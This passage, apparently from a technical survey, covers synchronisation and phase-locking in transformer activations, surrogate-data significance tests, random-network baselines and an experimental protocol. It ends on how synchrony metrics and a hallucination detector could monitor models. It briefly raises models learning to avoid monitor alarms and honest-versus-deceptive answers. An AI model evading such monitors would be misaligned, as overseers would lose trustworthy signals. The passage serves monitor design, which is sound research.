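$\kappa(1)$ measures the strength of the push, and $\kappa'(1)$ measures how quickly the pushes on two tokens become different as the tokens move apart. The condition therefore holds when the pushes are strong and similar for nearby tokens. The random MLP also must not be an odd function, which gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs.

Biases, the constants that an MLP adds to its values, greatly affect how fast tokens synchronise. In 128 dimensions with ReLU activation, the condition fails without biases. Tokens still synchronise eventually, but nearby ones approach each other at a rate of only 0.0039 per unit of time. When the biases are random with a standard deviation of 0.1, the condition holds and the rate is 0.956. Over 5 units of time, the distance between two nearby tokens would typically shrink by about 2% without biases and by a factor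 of about 120 with them.

Agazzi and colleagues ran simulations with 64 tokens and 150 layers, which corresponded to 5 units of time. They tested attractive, repulsive and no attention, using 5, 64 or 128 dimensions. Attractive attention sped up the collapse and repulsive attention counteracted it, but strong enough noise from MLPs with biases eventually overcame the repulsion. In a separate run with 2,000 layers and no attention, 64 tokens started nearly evenly spread over a sphere in four dimensions and gathered into clusters.

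Flipped signs can make R low even when tokens are synchronised, and the tanh activation function has a similar effect. Without biases, tanh makes the MLP an odd function, so the tokens gather at two opposite points. If 64 tokens were divided at random between those points, R would average about 0.10, slightly less than the 0.12 for unrelated directions in four dimensions. The average squared cosine would distinguish the opposite clusters, where it would be 1, from unrelated directions, where it would be about 0.25.

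All these simulations used random weights, so they describe transformers before training. They also show that a rise in R with depth isn't enough to conclude that attention is pulling tokens together. Researchers could test for this by comparing how similar tokens are within the same text and across different texts. Tokens from different texts go through the same MLPs but never attend to each other, so only the extra similarity within a text could come from attention between its tokens.

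### How far trained models follow the theory

Geshkovski and colleagues tested the trained language model ALBERT XLarge v2 on one paragraph from Wikipedia. The number of token pairs with a cosine similarity near 1 grew towards the last of the model's 24 layers, and the tokens clustered even more strongly when the researchers ran the model for 48 layers. ALBERT is an unusually good match for the theory because it uses the same weights in every layer.

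*Part 1*, the first post in a 2026 blog series, covers seven trained models: four sizes of GPT-2, two of ALBERT, and BERT-base. The prompts included English prose, a text in another language, code and mathematical notation. The main measure was the proportion of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9. This proportion reached about 1 in ALBERT-base and 0.87–0.97 in GPT-2 small on long prompts, but stayed below about 0.30 in ALBERT-xlarge even after 48 layers. In every model, clusters formed and persisted over runs of layers before reorganising, as the theory predicts.

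For GPT-2 small, even the lower figure of 0.87 implies an R of at least 0.88 if none of the remaining pairs has a negative cosine. But even randomly chosen tokens tend to have high cosines, so attention may not be responsible for such a high value, and the comparison between texts is needed here too.

According to the theory, the energy should increase at every layer, but the post found that it fell at some point in every model, for every prompt and value of $\beta$ tested. With identity matrices, tokens can only attract each other. A trained value matrix can push tokens apart by reversing the direction of what it copies, and MLPs can separate them too. Trained models therefore form clusters without the steady increase in energy on which the proof depends. *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers* (2026) develops a theory in which attention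 first gathers the tokens and training lets them escape.

The post is less convincing when it treats the slower collapse of the larger ALBERT model as a refutation of the theory. The theorem it cites guarantees clustering in three or more dimensions but does not specify how fast it happens. The comparison also involves only two models.

The post's untrained control, an ALBERT-base model with random weights, showed no clustering, and the post concludes that models learn to cluster. This is hard to reconcile with the simulations by Agazzi and colleagues and by Geshkovski and colleagues, in which tokens clustered under random query, key and value matrices. Perhaps the untrained model's tokens collapsed so completely that a clustering algorithm could find no separate groups. Measuring R at each layer would settle this, since R would be close to 1 after a collapse and much lower if the tokens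 had stayed apart.

### Models built from oscillators

Some networks contain phases by design. AKOrN, presented by Miyato and colleagues at ICLR in 2025, replaces ordinary artificial neurons with Kuramoto oscillators, which can interact through attention, convolution or fully connected layers. *Kuramoto Attention*, from June 2026, describes synchronisation in AKOrN as a way to bind features and compress information through competition.

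*Kuramoto Attention* itself builds a language model in which every coordinate of every token is a phase. An attention head computes weights $A_{t,u}$ from token $t$ to itself and earlier tokens $u$. For coordinate $j$, it then calculates

$$G_{t,j} = \sum_{u\le t} A_{t,u}\,e^{i\theta_{u,j}}, \qquad a_{t,j} = \sum_{u\le t} A_{t,u}\sin(\theta_{u,j}-\theta_{t,j})$$

The angle of $G_{t,j}$ is the average phase of the attended tokens, and $a_{t,j}$ pulls the token's own phase towards it. A learned gate scales this pull and can make it negative, so the layer can also push phases apart.

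These models are tiny, with 1 or 5 million parameters, but they predict text about as well as ordinary transformers of the same size. The table shows the average number of bits needed per byte of test text, where lower is better:

| Test data | Parameters | Kuramoto Attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1 million | 1.629 | 1.610 |
| Wikipedia | 5 million | 1.468 | 1.461 |
| Computer code | 1 million | 1.235 | 1.223 |
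| Computer code | 5 million | 1.127 | 1.137 |

One of the six larger Wikipedia models trained badly and raised that average. The median was 1.452, compared with 1.455 for the transformer. The synchronisation step is important to the design. In the smaller model, replacing the average of raw phases with a learned projection, as in ordinary attention, worsened the result by 0.25 bits. Removing the feed-forward block, which corresponds to an MLP, worsened it by 0.27 bits.

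Two order parameters describe the trained model. The local one, the length of $G_{t,j}$, measures how well the phases of the attended tokens agree, and it stayed near 1 in every layer. The global one weights all tokens equally, and it fell with depth. The paper interprets this as tokens synchronising with those they attend to while phases across the whole text remain varied.

The fall in the global measure is good evidence against collapse, but the high local measure needs a baseline. If a token puts 90% of its attention on one token, the local order parameter is at least 0.8, even if the phases of all the other tokens point the opposite way. Concentrated attention could therefore explain much of the high local value. Shuffling the phases between tokens while keeping the attention weights fixed would show how much it explains.

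### Removing the phase from Mamba-3

Mamba-3 is a state-space model, which processes text one token at a time and keeps its memory in a fixed-size state. Its state consists of pairs of numbers. At each token, the model shrinks every pair by a factor $\rho_t$, rotates it by an angle $\theta_t$, and adds new information. The factor and the angle both depend on the input. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (Liang and Song, 2026) shows that without new input, each pair behaves like a damped oscillator and spirals towards zero.

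The rotation helps the model track a changing state. In a parity task, the model must tell whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of 1s. Rotating the state by 180° for each 1 would solve this. Mamba-3 had a scaled accuracy of 100%, compared with about 3% for two variants whose states decayed without oscillating and 4% for a variant with fixed rotations.

In work reported in October 2026, Liang and Song set the rotation to zero in blocks of consecutive layers of pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models. Accuracy on a test of factual relations changed only modestly, and sometimes improved. On LAMBADA, where the model must use a whole passage to predict its last word, accuracy fell substantially for many choices of layers. The phase therefore seems to matter more for using context than for recalling facts.

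They also altered the rotations throughout the model and tested it on books. The table gives the perplexity of one version of Mamba-3, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which the model is choosing:

| Change | 2,000 tokens of context | 64,000 tokens of context |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Rotations set to zero | 68.0 | 851.5 |
| Rotations reversed | 152.3 | 1,526.5 |
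| Rotations shuffled among pairs | 50.2 | 149.4 |
| Shrinking factors shuffled | 114.5 | 125.3 |

Shuffling the shrinking factors did about the same damage at both lengths, while changing the rotations did much more damage in the longer context. In a second version of Mamba-3, the effect depended less on length, although removing the rotations still raised perplexity from 20.5 to 309.4 at 64,000 tokens. In the first version, removing them at that length also raised the cosine between the stored state and new information from 0.29 to 0.47 and made the state larger. Liang and Song suggest that rotation keeps old and new information from accumulating in the same direction.

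Another experiment resembles Fries's proposal that communication depends on the phase relation between sender and receiver. Mamba-3 applies rotations both when it writes information into its state and when it reads information out. Liang and Song removed these rotations for only the last 100 tokens of the longer context. Perplexity rose from 20.6 to 186.3 when they removed only the write rotations, to 250.9 when they removed only the read rotations, and to 42.8 when they removed both. A mismatch between writing and reading did far more harm than removing both rotations, so the relation between the two phases matters most.

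These interventions show that a trained model relies on its phases, but they don't show that a language model needs them. Liang and Song also trained models from scratch without rotation, and these remained stable in long contexts. On a set of long-context tasks, a model with 187 million parameters scored 9.53 with rotation and 9.76 without it. A model with 444 million parameters scored 13.22 with rotation and 10.61 without it, so rotation helped only the larger model.

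### Phases that a model can use

In *Kuramoto Attention* and Mamba-3, the phase is part of the state passed to the next step. Researchers can change it and observe the effect, which gives a synchrony measure a clear meaning. The direction of a token's vector has a similar role in an ordinary transformer, because normalisation removes most of the influence of the vector's length. But trained query and key matrices change which directions count as similar, so two tokens can have a high cosine and still pay little attention to each other.

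A filtered phase in GPT-2 is different because no block takes it as input. To shift one coordinate's phase by 90° at token 100, a researcher would have to change that coordinate at many surrounding tokens, including later ones. The model would respond to the new values at each token, and other changes to them could have the same effect without shifting the phase in the same way.

The angles in Llama's rotary embeddings affect attention, but they depend only on the tokens' positions, so they are the same for an honest answer and a deceptive one of equal length. Mamba-3's angles depend on the content of the text.

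## Surrogate-data tests for transformer activations

The chance levels calculated so far assume Gaussian signals, or phases that are equally likely to point in any direction. Real activations contain spikes, drifts and abrupt changes, so a formula may give the wrong chance level for their PLV or R. Surrogate data offer another way to estimate that level. A researcher makes many artificial copies of a recording, each lacking the property under test but otherwise resembling the original, then computes the same statistic on every copy.

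### The logic of the test

Theiler, Eubank and colleagues (1992), in *Testing for nonlinearity in time series*, set out the method at a time when researchers were looking for chaos in brain waves, sunspot counts and fluid flow. Ordinary autocorrelation could make a signal look chaotic when it wasn't, so they needed to know what a dull signal with the same autocorrelation would produce. The test has four steps:

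1. State a null hypothesis, which is a simple explanation of the data. For example, two channels might be unrelated, each with the power spectrum that we measured.
2. Generate surrogates for which this hypothesis is true.
3. Run the whole analysis on every surrogate, including the filter and the Hilbert transform.
4. Compare the result from the real recording with the results from the surrogates.

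If $b$ of $S$ surrogates reach or exceed the real value, the rank p-value is

$$p = \frac{1+b}{1+S}$$

The p-value formula adds 1 to both the numerator and the denominator because the real recording counts as one of the possible draws. With $S$ surrogates, the p-value can't be smaller than $1/(1+S)$, so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 surrogates, or 39 if both unusually high and unusually low values count.

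Theiler and colleagues mostly used a quicker measure, the distance from the surrogates' mean in standard deviations, but they considered ranks more robust. In *Surrogate time series*, Schreiber and Schmitz (2000) advise against this measure because it implicitly assumes a bell curve. The PLV of unrelated channels follows a Rayleigh distribution. By our calculation, it is at least three standard deviations above its mean about once in 180 tries, compared with once in 740 for a bell curve.

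Step 3 matters because the order of shuffling and filtering affects the false-alarm rate. Suppose a researcher filters two unrelated channels of 256 tokens, computes their phases, and then shuffles the phases to make surrogates. The shuffled phases behave like 256 independent samples, so 95% of the surrogates have a PLV below about 0.11. But the real phases contain only about 26 independent samples, and unrelated channels with that few samples exceed 0.11 about 74% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Shuffling the raw activations and then filtering them raises the threshold to 0.34, which is correct if the original channels are white noise.

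Testing many pairs of channels requires either many more surrogates or a different statistic. A standard correction for the 8,128 pairs in Ugail and Howard's recording would need at least 162,559 surrogates before any single pair could be significant. An option that needs far fewer is to compare the largest PLV among all pairs in the real recording with the largest PLV in each surrogate. Even 19 surrogates are enough to test whether any pair is locked this way. Theiler and colleagues raise a similar problem with trying several statistics, since one of them may look significant by luck. Schreiber and Schmitz add that choosing the statistic after looking at the data makes the comparison with surrogates unfair.

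### Surrogates made from recorded activations

The simplest surrogate is a random reordering of a channel's values, so the null hypothesis is that the values are independent over time. Almost any text would produce activations that violate this hypothesis. Schreiber and Schmitz say that independence is not an interesting hypothesis for most time series problems.

A circular shift moves one channel along the text and wraps values from the end back to the start. If channel $y$ is shifted by 80 tokens, its value at token 20 is paired with channel $x$'s value at token 100. The shifted channel keeps its spectrum and its shape, apart from one artificial join, but loses its alignment with the other channel. The drawback is that few shifts are useful. In the band that Ugail and Howard used, values stay related for about ten tokens, so 256 tokens allow about 24 distinct shifts and the smallest possible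 p-value is 0.04. A text that filled GPT-2's context of 1,024 tokens would allow about 100 shifts.

Phase randomisation can produce any number of surrogates. The Fourier transform breaks a channel down into waves, one for each frequency $f$, with amplitude $A(f)$ and phase $\phi(f)$. This phase is one number for the whole text, unlike the phase at each token that the Hilbert transform gives. We then add an independent random angle $\alpha(f)$ at every frequency and transform back:

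$$\tilde{x}(t) = \mathcal{F}^{-1}\left\{A(f)\,e^{i[\phi(f)+\alpha(f)]}\right\}$$

The angle at $-f$ must be the negative of the angle at $f$ so that the surrogate is real-valued. The surrogate has the same power spectrum as the original, and therefore the same autocorrelation if we treat the series as a loop. If every channel gets its own random angles, all relationships between channels disappear.

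Prichard and Theiler (1994), in *Generating surrogate data for time series with several simultaneously measured variables*, proposed adding the same random angles to every channel's phases instead. This leaves the amplitudes and the phase differences $\phi_k(f)-\phi_j(f)$ unchanged. The correlations between two channels at every lag depend only on these quantities, so the surrogates keep all linear relationships between channels.

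These two kinds of surrogate give opposite results for the skip connection. In the earlier example, an independent write with half the stream's standard deviation left a PLV of 0.81 between neighbouring states. Surrogates with separate random angles would have a PLV of about 0.17, so the test would correctly reject the null hypothesis, because the states are related. Surrogates with common angles would have a PLV of about 0.81, so the test wouldn't reject it. Common-angle surrogates account for mixing, but they also account for any real interaction that takes the form of a linear correlation, so the test would miss a head that copies a signal from one place to another.

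Prichard and Theiler applied the common-angle method to two minutes of EEG from 16 channels, using a measure of complexity instead of the PLV. The EEG differed significantly from their 39 surrogates, but sometimes by only a few per cent, which Prichard and Theiler call significant but not substantial. With long texts and thousands of prompts, tests on transformers will often produce small but significant differences, so researchers should report the size of a difference along with its p-value.

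### Spikes and loose ends

Phase-randomised values tend to follow a bell curve, whatever the original values looked like. This is a problem for coordinates with massive activations. If a coordinate is near zero except for one enormous value, phase randomisation spreads that spike over the whole text. Amplitude-adjusted surrogates avoid this in three steps:

1. Draw random values from a bell curve and arrange them so that the largest is where the channel's largest value is, the second largest where its second largest is, and so on.
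2. Randomise the phases of this new series.
3. Arrange the channel's original values in the same rank order as the randomised series.

The surrogate then contains exactly the original values, and the spike remains but at a different token. The null hypothesis also becomes broader. In *Improved surrogate data for nonlinearity tests*, it is that the data come from a linear Gaussian process observed through some invertible function, which may stretch or compress the values.

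This method makes the spectrum slightly too flat when a series is short and strongly correlated, as the values along a text often are. Schreiber and Schmitz correct this by alternately restoring the original spectrum and the original values until neither step changes the series much. They also recommend comparing the linear properties of the surrogates with those of the data before running the test, because even a tiny mismatch can cause a false rejection.

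Treating a series as a loop also causes a problem when its two ends differ. The jump between them contains waves of every frequency, and randomising their phases spreads the jump across the surrogate as small, rapid wiggles. Schreiber and Schmitz demonstrated this with a smooth simulated series of 1,500 points, in which the jump contributed only 0.45% of the total power but visibly roughened the surrogate. They solved the problem by cutting the series to 1,350 points with matching ends. GPT-2's slow position waves could easily cause such a mismatch, so researchers should either subtract them or choose a stretch of text whose activations match at both ends.

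### Swapping texts and keeping covariances

Text swapping runs many texts of equal length through the model and pairs layer 5's activations from one text with layer 10's from another, leaving each recorded series intact. Neuroscientists swap trials in the same way. The surrogates keep effects of position and the typical shape of each channel, but lose any relationship that depends on both layers having processed the same text. This removes the effects of common input from that text as well as coupling between the layers, so a significant result could come from either.

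Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) proposed a more elaborate method because they were concerned that researchers could find almost any pattern in a large enough set of neurons. Their method treats the recording as a table with three axes (time, neurons and experimental conditions) and calculates the covariances along each axis separately. It then draws surrogates from the most random distribution that has the same means and covariances on average. *Network dynamics underlying OFF responses in the auditory cortex* uses three versions, which preserve the covariances over time only, over time and neurons, or over all three axes. For a transformer, the axes could be tokens, coordinates and texts.

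Smooth data can easily appear to rotate, so neuroscientists often use this test for rotations. *Neural ensemble dynamics in dorsal motor cortex during speech* applies it to recordings from people with paralysis, to find out whether the rotations are surprising given how smooth and correlated the activity is. With layers as the time axis, the test would also be a stricter control than shuffling the layers for the rotations Fernando and Guitchounts reported. The covariances between layers fully describe a Gaussian random walk, so surrogates that preserve them would turn about as often as the random walk.

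The test's result depends on the number of channels. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* found significant rotations in the neurons, but they were no longer significant when the number of neurons was reduced to match the much smaller number of muscle signals. Comparing a small model with a large one would require the same number of channels from each.

The table summarises what each method can show about phase-locking between two channels:

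| Surrogate | Keeps | Destroys | Meaning of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled samples | Each channel's values | Smoothness and all links between channels | The order of the values matters somewhere |
| Circular shift | Each channel's values, spectrum and shape | Alignment between channels | The channels are aligned, for whatever reason |
| Separate random phases | Each channel's spectrum | Links between channels, spikes and local events | The channels are related, or they are not stationary and Gaussian |
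| Common random phases | All spectra and linear correlations | Nonlinear structure and local events | Linear correlation doesn't explain the PLV, or the text changes partway |
| Amplitude-adjusted phases | Each channel's values and, roughly, its spectrum | The same links as the separate or common random phases used | As for those phases, but unusual values alone are not the cause |
| Swapped texts | Each channel in full, including effects of position | Links specific to one text | The layers share something about the text |
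| Maximum entropy | Means, and covariances along the chosen axes | Structure that those covariances can't describe | The pattern is more than a by-product of those covariances |

### What shuffling did to a test of speech tracking

Neuroscientists have compared several of these methods on the same data. In *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026) analyzed EEG from 121 people who listened to a nearly 15-minute story. They used a linear decoder to reconstruct eight features of the speech, such as its loudness over time (the envelope) and the moments when words began, then correlated each reconstruction with the real feature in five-second windows.

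One of the highest correlations came from a deliberately useless feature, the speech envelope filtered to between 1 and 1.1 Hz. A band this narrow leaves almost a pure wave, which contains hardly any information about the speech, and the decoder only has to match its phase. The PLV has the same weakness, since a narrower filter raises its chance level.

Geirnaert and colleagues then compared four ways to estimate the correlation expected by chance for the ordinary envelope. Shuffling gave by far the narrowest range. The envelope and the decoder's reconstruction both change slowly, but a shuffled envelope jumps at random. A smooth series correlates only weakly with a jagged one, so nearly all the shuffled correlations were close to zero. Real correlations looked high by comparison, even when two unrelated smooth signals would have produced them just as easily.

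Small circular shifts left the envelope partly aligned with itself, so the average chance correlation was above zero. The envelope stays correlated with itself for about 2.5 seconds in either direction, so 100 independent shifts would need a window of at least 4.25 minutes. Phase randomisation avoided this problem and gave a broad, smooth distribution, but it gave every surrogate the same spectrum and destroyed sharp events such as the beginnings of sounds.

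Geirnaert and colleagues chose misalignment, which compares the reconstruction with a different part of the same story. This keeps the natural variety of speech, and a significant result means the brain activity matches the speech the person heard better than it matches other speech. They don't claim that misalignment is best for every purpose, because each method tests a different null hypothesis. Misalignment is closely related to swapping texts in a transformer.

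Misalignment needs a lot of data, so they reduced the number of surrogates by fitting a normal distribution to the chance correlations after a standard transformation. On average, this estimated the significance threshold to within about 0.5%. A similar shortcut should work for the PLV: estimate the effective number of samples $n$ as 1 divided by the surrogates' average squared PLV, then use the earlier formula $p \approx e^{-n\,\text{PLV}^2}$. With 1,000 independent surrogates, $n$ would be accurate to about 3%. Both the formula and the 3% figure assume that the squared PLV follows an exponential distribution under the null hypothesis, which researchers should check.

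### A text changes as it goes on

Phase randomisation assumes that a signal is stationary, meaning that its statistics stay the same throughout. Text often isn't stationary. A model's answer might start with a paragraph, continue with a numbered list and end with code, and a channel may have a regular rhythm only in the list. Phase randomisation spreads that rhythm over the whole text. The real recording then differs from its surrogates because its rhythm is confined to the list, even if the channels are unrelated.

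Schreiber and Schmitz warn that the usual test doesn't distinguish rejections caused by nonlinearity from those caused by changing statistics. *Band-phase-randomized Surrogates to assess nonlinearity in non-stationary time series* (2011) describes several attempts to solve this problem. One divides the signal into roughly stationary segments, randomises each and rejoins them. Another, the small-shuffle method, uses a modified form of shuffling for signals with trends.

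Segments would suit a text with clear parts, provided they are long enough. Sixty-four tokens contain only about six cycles of a ten-token wave, so a surrogate made from them can't vary much. Schreiber and Schmitz describe a more flexible method, in which the user specifies the properties to preserve and an optimisation program rearranges the values until the surrogate has them. They used it to preserve the changing average and variance of 1,500 daily returns on a German bond future. For a transformer, the program could preserve each channel's average and variance in every part of the text.

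Swapping texts is simpler if all the texts have the same layout. A researcher could use answers that each contain a 100-token explanation, a 100-token calculation and a short conclusion. The swapped series would then change at the same points as the real ones.

### Controls that only a transformer allows

All the methods above rearrange recorded activations. With a transformer, researchers can also change the input or the model and record new activations.

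In the **shuffled-token test**, the model processes the same tokens in random order. This keeps the skip connection, the position signal and the vocabulary but removes grammar, meaning and regular punctuation. If the PLV stays equally high, none of the removed features is necessary for it. If it falls, the cause might be the loss of meaning or the loss of evenly spaced commas. Shuffled text is also unlike the training data, so the model may process it unusually.

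Surrogate data can come from two models that process the same text separately, with one layer recorded from each. The models can't influence each other, so any phase-locking beyond chance must come from common input. They have to split the text into the same tokens, and the measure can't depend on matching coordinates. The result is a lower bound on the locking that common input produces within one model. Two layers of that model may both respond to a feature of the text that the other model ignores, so extra locking between them isn't necessarily due to interaction.

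Applying the same random rotation to both layers tests whether the original axes matter, as described earlier. Applying a different random rotation to each layer also breaks the match between their coordinates. Suppose a stream has 1,024 independent coordinates of equal size, and each has a correlation of 0.89 with itself in the next layer. After separate rotations, the correlation between matching coordinates would typically have a magnitude of about 0.03. A large drop in PLV would then show only that the skip connection copies each coordinate to the same position in the next layer, which we already know.

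One surrogate is a copy of the model with random weights, run on the same text. The copy has learned nothing, but it still has skip connections, and a repeated token still starts from the same embedding each time. Phase-locking that also appears in the copy therefore doesn't require learned computation. But the comparison can mislead if the random blocks add larger or smaller outputs to the residual stream than the trained blocks do. For example, suppose all block outputs are independent of the stream, and have half the stream's standard deviation in the trained model but the same standard deviation as the stream in the random one. The phase-locking value (PLV) between neighbouring states would be 0.81 in the trained model and 0.60 in the random one, even though no block in either model responds to its input. Researchers should therefore match the size of the block outputs, relative to the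 stream, in the two models.

No control covers every explanation of a high PLV:

| Explanation | Most direct control | What the control leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth signals with few independent samples | Swapped texts, circular shifts or separate random phases | Mixing and common input |
| Mixing through the skip connection | Recording the writes instead of the stream | Common input to both blocks |
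| Common input from the text | The same text in another model | Features that only one model detects |
| The choice of axes | The same random rotation in both layers | Everything that doesn't depend on axes |
| The architecture | Untrained weights with writes of matching size | What the trained model uses the locking for |

A result can also pass one test because of a problem that another would catch. For example, phase-locking caused by commas would disappear when the texts are swapped and probably weaken in an untrained model, so it would look learned and specific to the text. Comparison with the second model would reveal the problem, since that model also responds to the commas.

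### Measures that random networks pass

Research on other interpretability methods shows how much these controls can change a conclusion. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model described each feature, then used the description to judge which marked tokens had activated the feature. Researchers commonly treat a high score on this task as a sign that a feature is meaningful.

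Heap and colleagues repeated the procedure on randomised versions of the same models. They used the weights from before training, and also replaced each trained weight matrix with noise of the same mean and variance, either randomising the token embeddings too or leaving them as trained. In many settings, the scores were similar to those of the trained models. The scores fell almost to chance only when every occurrence of a token received a new random embedding. An untrained network can therefore produce describable features, as long as each token always has the same embedding.

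The random models' features were simpler, however. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in the random models still responded to only one or a few. Heap and colleagues also cite studies that separated trained from random networks more clearly. In earlier work, the scores distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers, and in another study, autoencoders found much more structure in a trained chess model than in a random one. In their own experiments, the gap between trained and random models was wider for the smallest models. They conclude that the scores are useful but insufficient, and recommend routinely comparing results against random baselines.

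*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the same argument about interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the brain that appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing thousands of places at once.

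That correction is not enough for neural networks, because even a random network contains information about its input. The paper proposes computing the statistic on the trained network and on many randomised ones, then using the rank p-value. In its main example, linear probes classified film reviews as positive or negative from the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018. The probes did far better than guessing at every layer, but at no layer did they do significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100 copies of BERT with random weights.

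A second test used probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, and only the middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers may still contain grammatical information, because much of it is already present in the token embeddings and survives a pass through random layers. A probe can therefore beat guessing even where the trained layers have added nothing. In a third test, probes predicted the location of places from their names. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance, and random blocks reduced this to 38%. The trained model's final layers were clearly better than the random copies, so training had added some information about location.

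The paper lists several other baselines, including partly trained models and models in which a single block has random weights. A single random block would be especially useful for studying synchrony. If randomising a block between two layers leaves them equally locked, their locking doesn't depend on what that block learned.

### Calibration against networks trained on something else

In *PHYSSAE*, Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026) used a stricter baseline for networks that solve equations from physics. These networks aren't transformers, but they present the same problem because their activations vary smoothly and many smooth quantities resemble each other. They trained 36 networks on 12 equations and tested whether the hidden layers represented particular physical quantities. For each of the first six equations, they compared the results with those from five untrained networks and 15 networks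 trained on the other five equations.

Shuffling was useless as a control because every smooth quantity passed it easily. The baseline networks were a much stricter test, and only 16 of 25 quantities were easier to read from the trained network's activations than from those of 95% of the baseline networks. For the heat equation, whose solution is a smooth hump, a linear probe could recover the quantities almost perfectly from any network, even an untrained one.

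This threshold is slightly more lenient than it sounds. With 20 baseline networks, the 95th percentile is close to the second-highest value, so a trained network could pass even if one baseline did better, which would give a rank p-value of 2/21, or about 0.10. The 15 trained baselines also came from only five equations, so they weren't fully independent.

The next stage of the study is more convincing because Patil and colleagues wrote down five predictions, with their thresholds and scoring rules, before training networks on three new equations. They required the proportion of variance explained by a probe to exceed the baseline by 0.05. All five predictions held, and 23 of the 24 individual comparisons passed. In one equation, a probe explained 99% of the variance of the diffusion term in the trained network, compared with a baseline threshold of 15%. One prediction was that a simple quantity,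 the size of the solution, would not exceed the baselines by the required margin. It did not, and this correct negative result makes the test's positive results easier to trust.

For language models, the equivalent baseline would be a model with the same architecture trained on a different kind of data. If a model trained only on stories showed the same increase in synchrony on mathematical text as a model that can solve mathematical problems, the increase would have little to do with solving them.

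### A protocol for testing synchrony during reasoning

Suppose someone claims that layers 12 and 20 of Llama 3.1 8B phase-lock more strongly when the model reasons. The following test combines the controls needed to check this claim.

**1. The researchers fix the analysis first.** They use a small set of pilot texts to choose the layers, filter, statistic and threshold, and record these choices before collecting the real data. The signal is the length of the vector that each layer's MLP writes at every token. It gives one series per layer, doesn't depend on the choice of axes, and excludes copying through the skip connection. The filter keeps frequencies from 0.05 to 0.15 cycles per token. If the researchers want to search all 496 pairs of layers, they have to compare the largest difference in the real data with the largest difference in each surrogate.

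To keep the text the same in both conditions, researchers collect 100 written solutions to mathematical problems and put an error in half of them. The model processes each solution twice, once after an instruction to check the reasoning and once after an instruction of equal length to check the spelling, so the solution's tokens and their positions are the same both times. Each time, the model then has to say whether the solution is correct. If it isn't more accurate after the reasoning instruction, the two conditions may not differ in the way the claim requires.

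The researchers compute the phase-locking value (PLV) over 512 tokens of each solution, after discarding the tokens near both ends, where the filter is unreliable. They then pair layer 12's series from each solution with layer 20's series from every other solution in the same condition, and subtract the average PLV of these mismatched pairs. This average estimates the chance level, which can differ between conditions. With activity spread over the filter's whole band, 512 tokens give about 51 independent samples and an average chance PLV of 0.12. If one instruction narrowed the activity to a band of 0.06 cycles per token, the average chance PLV would rise to 0.16 without any coupling.

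**4. Testing the difference.** For each problem, they subtract the spelling condition's corrected PLV from the reasoning condition's, then average the 100 differences. If the instruction makes no difference, the two labels are interchangeable within each problem, so they swap the labels at random, independently for each problem, and recompute the average 999 times. If seven of the 999 averages are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 8/1,000, or 0.008. When the true locking is weak, 100 problems should give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of about 0.026. The matched texts should make the test somewhat more sensitive than this, because they remove some of the variation between conditions.

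**5. Common-input check.** The researchers repeat the analysis with layer 12 of the 8B model and layer 50 of Llama 3.1 70B. The 70B model splits text into the same tokens, and its layer 50 of 80 is at the same relative depth as layer 20 of 32 in the 8B model. The two models never exchange information. If the difference between conditions is just as large here, the instruction has probably changed how both models respond to certain tokens, and the difference can be explained without any interaction between the layers.

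**6. Architecture check.** They repeat step 4 on at least 19 copies of the 8B model with random weights, after matching the size of the writes. If the trained model shows a larger difference than all 19 copies, the p-value is 0.05. They should also report the differences, because the trained model's can be larger than every copy's by only a tiny amount.

A third block that writes to the residual stream before layer 12 could still influence both layers 12 and 20. To check this, the researchers replace layer 12's MLP write at each token with its average over all problems and measure how much layer 20's write changes. If the extra phase-locking arises because layer 12 influences layer 20 more strongly, the change should be larger in the reasoning condition. Removing any large write disturbs later layers, so the researchers also need a comparison. Patil and colleagues compared each feature with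 unrelated features whose removal changed the network's output by the same amount. The same approach would work here with the writes of other layers.

Layer 12 may still matter even if the intervention changes nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two components each copy the input, and the output is on when either component is on. Removing one component has no effect because the other still passes the input to the output. To test for this, the researchers would have to remove layer 12's write together with the writes of other layers that might supply the same information.

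## What a synchrony metric must show to help monitor a model

A monitor scores a model's activity and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A synchrony metric would be worth using for this if it passed six tests:

- It adds information to what the output already shows, including the text's length, its repetitiveness and the probabilities of its tokens.
- It beats or improves a linear probe on the same activations.
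- It works on new prompts and other models.
- It raises few false alarms.
- Operators can compute it while the model is still writing.
- It keeps working after further training, including training that might teach the model to avoid alarms.

Ugail and Howard leave to future work whether their GPT-2 index is linked to output quality, so even the first test remains unresolved for that index. The closest working example is a detector that uses frequencies instead of synchrony.

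### HSAD, a detector based on frequencies across layers

Li, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a detector called HSAD for hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements that a model presents as fact. They took the idea from research on lying, in which people's EEG frequencies change when they make something up. HSAD treats depth as time:

1. The model answers a question, and the detector reads the activations at the end of the answer.
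2. In every layer, it records the attention write, the stream after that write, the MLP write, and the stream after that. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so each of its 4,096 coordinates gives a series of 128 values.
3. A Fourier transform splits each series into waves. The detector keeps only the size of the largest one, ignoring the constant part.
4. A small neural network, trained on labelled answers, turns the 4,096 sizes into a probability that the answer is a hallucination.

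For a coordinate with values $X_0, \dots, X_{N-1}$, the size in step 3 is

$$A = \max_{1\le k<N}\left|\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} X_n\, e^{-2\pi i kn/N}\right|$$

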